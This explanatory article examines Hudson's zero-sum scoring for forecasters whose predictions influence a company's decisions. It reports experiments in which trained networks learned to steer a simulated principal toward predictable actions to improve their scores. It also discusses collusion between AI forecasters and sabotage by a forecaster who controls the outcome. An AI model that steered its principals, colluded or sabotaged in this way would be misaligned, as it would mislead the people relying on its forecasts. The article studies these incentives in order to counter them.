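The forecasters can still steer the company if its list of actions is too vague. "Launch in autumn" leaves the price and the advertising open, and a forecast might influence those. The company can list detailed plans instead, but there may be thousands of them. Hudson shows that the company can find the best plan by repeatedly splitting the list in half and asking the forecasters what would happen if it chose from each half. With 1,024 plans, this takes ten comparisons. One comparison is enough if a separate forecaster first predicts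 which plan the company will choose, and the company then compares that plan with all the others together.

If the company wants reliable forecasts for several actions, it can choose among them at random. The decision markets described earlier had to give every action, even terrible ones, some chance of being chosen, and divide the scores by that chance. Zero-sum scoring requires neither, so the company can draw only from actions it is willing to take, and it never faces a payment of $93,750 for one unlucky draw. But an action with a 1% chance carries only 1% of the usual incentive, so a forecast that is wrong by 0.3 would cost Nora 90 cents instead of $90.

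### Experiments with trained models

Hudson tested the method on small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. Another network, set up at random, determined the true probabilities of the outcomes. A simulated principal with random preferences chose among the actions at random, favouring those with forecasts of outcomes it preferred. The training procedure took account of how each forecast changed the principal's choice, so it directly rewarded forecasters for steering that choice.

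The first experiment compared ordinary training with two zero-sum versions. In one, the network competed against a fixed copy of itself that made identical forecasts. In the other, Hudson randomly switched off parts of the network to get two different forecasts, then trained them against each other.

The network trained in the ordinary way became the most accurate about the actions the principal chose, because it steered the principal towards predictable ones. Its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the principal's utility stopped improving. Accuracy and utility kept rising under both zero-sum versions. Steering also reinforced itself in ordinary training, because the worse the network's forecast for an action became, the more it gained by steering the principal away from that action, and the less incentive it had to correct the forecast.

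The second experiment started with networks that had already learned to steer. Competition against an identical copy worked about as well as ignoring the effect of forecasts on the principal's choice, as expected, since the two methods adjust the network in nearly the same way. Competition between two different forecasts removed the steering faster and more completely than ignoring the effect did, and left the principal better off. The results changed little when Hudson averaged the forecasts, used the quadratic rule or trained the networks on historical data first.

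For networks trained step by step like these, the simpler fix achieves much of the benefit. The case for competition is stronger for a system that works out for itself which forecast would score best, but experiments on these small networks don't test that.

### When one forecaster knows more

The method's main weakness is its assumption that all forecasters know the same things. Suppose Nora knows that a launch has a 0.5 chance of success in autumn and only 0.05 in spring, while Tom wrongly believes the chances are 0.3 in autumn and 0.35 in spring. If Nora is honest, the company launches in autumn and she expects to win $40 from Tom. If she instead matches Tom's 0.3 for autumn, the company follows his forecast and launches in spring. She then expects to win $90 with her honest forecast for spring, although the launch will almost certainly fail. Because she expects to win more when Tom's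 forecast is further from the truth, she has an incentive to steer the company toward the season he has misjudged most.

In the extreme case, Tom knows nothing and reports 0.5 for everything. His quadratic score is then always $750, so subtracting it is the same as charging Nora a fixed fee. She again wants the more predictable action, as she would if she were working alone, although the optimistic rule makes it harder for her to get it chosen.

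In a 2024 report to funders, Hudson described this as the only planned result the project had not achieved, and thought a solution was unlikely to exist without unrealistic assumptions. The problem made no difference in the toy experiments, even when the networks had different information. Hudson has since worked mainly on other questions. Principled Agents, a nonprofit Hudson founded, tries to define goals that powerful AI systems could safely pursue, such as goals that give a system no reason to avoid being shut down.

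The practical remedy for AI forecasters is to run the same model twice, so that both copies have the same information. This works only if each copy treats the other's report as fixed. If a copy expects the other to match whatever it reports, it expects a payment of zero in every case, so the payment gives it no reason to lie or to be honest. With human consultants, the company can give both the same documents and let them question the same staff. They will still differ in skill, though, and the more they talk to each other, the more easily they can collude.

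### Collusion and shared interests

Colluding forecasters can't make extra money from the scores, because whatever one gains the other loses. This is an advantage over most of the earlier rules, but it doesn't stop forecasters from colluding for gains outside the scoring. Suppose a spring launch would bring Nora and Tom $200 each in other work. If both report 0.2 for autumn, the company chooses spring. Either of them could win $90 by breaking the agreement but would lose the $200, so the agreement holds. The company could increase the $90 to $270 by raising the scale of the scores to $3,000.

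The forecasters may also agree to skip research. If only Nora does the week of research from the earlier examples, she expects to win $160 from Tom. If both do it, each spends a week working and expects no net gain from the scores. Consultants who compete only once should both do the research if it costs each of them less than $160, but those who compete every month have good reason to skip it and collect their fees.

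Collusion may be easier for AI systems, which can sometimes show each other their code. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists collusion between AI agents and how to define independence between models as open problems. It cites Hudson's preprint as earlier work on incentives for forecasts that affect the events they predict, but still treats the right incentive as an open question.

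### Forecasters who can act in secret

A forecaster might also try to win by making the event harder to predict. This helps her only if she knows something about the event that her rivals don't, and the surest way to know more is to control the event. If everyone can see what she has done, she gains nothing, because all the scores fall together.

Suppose all the forecasters correctly give a launch a 0.7 chance of success, and one of them is an engineer who can wreck it. She reports that failure is certain and then causes it. Her score is $1,000 and each rival's is $510, so she is paid the difference of $490. Under the ordinary quadratic rule, the same plan gained her $210. Competition more than doubles the reward for sabotage because she now also profits from her rivals' errors. A company that uses the optimistic rule also gets no warning from her forecast, because the rule counts only the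 highest forecast.

Rivals who know about her power may still be unable to protect themselves. If she can force either result and secretly tosses a coin to decide, their best report is 0.5, and she wins $250 every time.

If the engineer reports certain failure and her rivals report certain success, she receives $1,000 after a failure and owes $1,000 after a success. The company could remove that gap with an outcome bonus, but it would have to offer each forecaster $2,000, compared with $1,000 under the ordinary quadratic rule. It would also have to say in advance which outcome it prefers. Joint scoring is therefore suitable for outside advisers and for AI models that can only make predictions, but not for engineers.

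### One expert to recommend and another to predict

A company with two experts can get a good decision and an honest forecast in a simpler way:

1. The first expert recommends an action and receives a share of the results.
2. The second expert sees the recommendation and forecasts what will happen if the company follows it.
3. The company follows the recommendation, whatever the forecast, and pays the second expert by an ordinary strictly proper rule.

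If the first expert receives $1,000 for a successful launch, she expects $500 from autumn and $250 from spring, so she recommends autumn. The second expert can't change the date, so he does best to report 0.5. Neither needs to know what the other knows, which avoids the main weakness of zero-sum scoring. The first expert has no reason to sabotage the launch, but the second does, so the company should either choose a second expert who can't affect the launch or give him a bonus if it succeeds.

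This costs more, an average of $1,250 in the example, while zero-sum scoring costs only the fees. The company also learns less about the actions it rejects. And it has to follow the recommendation even when the forecast is alarming, because otherwise the second expert could steer the company towards a more predictable action.

Hudson objects to paying for results mainly because the principal has to put a value on them. That can be hard, and an adviser paid according to the principal's verdict may try to influence the verdict instead of the result. Zero-sum scoring avoids this because the principal only compares forecasts and never pays more for one outcome than another. But comparing forecasts can be harder than judging one result, especially if each forecast covers hundreds of possible outcomes. For a product launch, where the company can easily measure success, it is better to divide the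 work between two experts.

Boeken and colleagues call Hudson's method a notable solution. Their own methods, described earlier, work with only one forecaster if either the options differ enough in value or the principal can observe repeated outcomes.

Zero-sum scoring is most useful when no payment for results can match the principal's preferences, as with the hospital manager who wanted to draw lots between two patients. The manager could score two equally informed forecasters against each other, have them predict the results of treating each patient and of drawing lots, and then choose the draw.
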